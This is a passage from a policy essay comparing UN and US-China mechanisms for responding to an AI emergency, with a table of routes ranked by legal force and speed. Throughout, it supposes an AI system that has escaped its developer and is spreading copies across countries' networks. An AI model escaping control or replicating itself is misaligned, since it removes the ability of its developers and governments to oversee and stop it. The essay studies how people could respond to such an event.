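The United States might also reject the panel's findings. It voted against the appointments and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine abstained because one of the members is Russian. Even so, a finding signed by experts from the United States, China and Russia would be hard for any of the three governments to dismiss as foreign propaganda.

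The UN's arrangements for chemical weapons offer a better model than the yearly report. Since 1987 the Secretary-General has been able to investigate an alleged chemical attack at any member's request, using experts whom governments nominate in advance. The Council does not vote, so nobody can veto the investigation. In 2013 Ban Ki-moon sent a team to Syria under this arrangement. Talks over access kept it out for about five months, but it was in Damascus when rockets filled with sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta on 21 August. Its report, published 26 days later, confirmed that sarin had been used, but the team had no mandate to say who fired the rockets.

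The Assembly could create a similar mechanism for AI and draw some of the experts from the scientific panel. Most of the panel's members are academics or policy specialists, so the mechanism would also need engineers who can read an agent's traces and follow network connections. The greatest danger would be delay over access. The home government could refuse to let the experts into the developer's offices, as Syria kept Ban's team waiting. But much of the evidence would be on the victims' machines, as it was at Hugging Face, and an affected country could hand that over the same day. That evidence might be enough to show that a system was active and spreading, which is what the Council would need for a determination.

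### The American and Chinese incident channel

After Presidents Trump and Xi met, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. Axios reported that the American government called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement the next day called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but neither government seems to have published an account of one. Neither seems to have explained what would count as an incident, who would answer, or how soon.

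The closest precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A similar promise on AI would help most in the first hours, when one government might mistake an escaped system for an attack by the other. It would only work if the other government answered the call. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

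A bilateral channel could compete with the Council. Two governments that can talk privately have less reason to report a failure to the other thirteen Council members, and they might agree to keep quiet about each other's incidents. Countries where the copies were running could learn of them late or not at all. Russia, which is outside the arrangement, may resent it. Sputnik reported in October that a Russian deputy foreign minister was concerned about the American use of "super intelligence" for AI.

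There is stronger evidence that a private agreement between two permanent members makes a Council resolution easier to pass. By the summer of 2013, Russia and China had vetoed three drafts on Syria. On 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed in Geneva on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons, although they still disagreed about who had fired the rockets in the Ghouta attack. The Council unanimously adopted the plan 13 days later as Resolution 2118, which bound Syria to cooperate.

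The same sequence seems possible for an AI system that began in China or the United States. The two governments could use the channel to agree on the technical facts without settling who was at fault, and the Council could then turn their agreement into an order to the countries hosting the copies. Talks between the two governments cannot bind other countries, such as Brazil or Indonesia, so if copies had spread there, the channel would be a good place to begin but could not replace a resolution. In 2013, however, the Council took 13 days to act even after the hardest bargaining was over, and it would have to move much faster against an AI system.

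### The routes compared

The speeds below come from past uses where there are any, and are otherwise estimates.

| Route | Legal force | Speed | Who can block it | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniting for Peace | Recommendation | 3 to 5 days after a veto | More than a third of the members voting | Yes, but not for AI |
| Letter under Article 99 | Forces a Council meeting, no orders | Same day | Nobody can block the letter, but a permanent member can veto what follows | Yes, but not for AI |
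| Emergency Platform | None, coordination only | Probably days | Governments declined to create it | No |
| Special session on advanced AI | Recommendation | Weeks or months | A majority that does not ask for it | No |
| Chinese proposals for UN emergency response | Not settled | Unknown | Any major AI power, by staying out | No |
| UN scientific panel | None, findings only | Yearly, or weeks with a new mandate | The developer or its home state, by withholding records | Not in an emergency |
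| US–China incident channel | None known | Hours, if both sides answer | Either government | No publicly known use |

A government facing a veto could use several of these routes at once. It could ask the Secretary-General for a letter on the first day, give its server logs to independent experts on the second, and start collecting votes in the Assembly before the Council met. The veto would oblige the Assembly to hold a debate within ten working days, but an emergency session could begin much sooner. None of these steps would compel an unwilling host to act. To do that, other governments would have to cut their connections to its networks or persuade the permanent member to change its vote.
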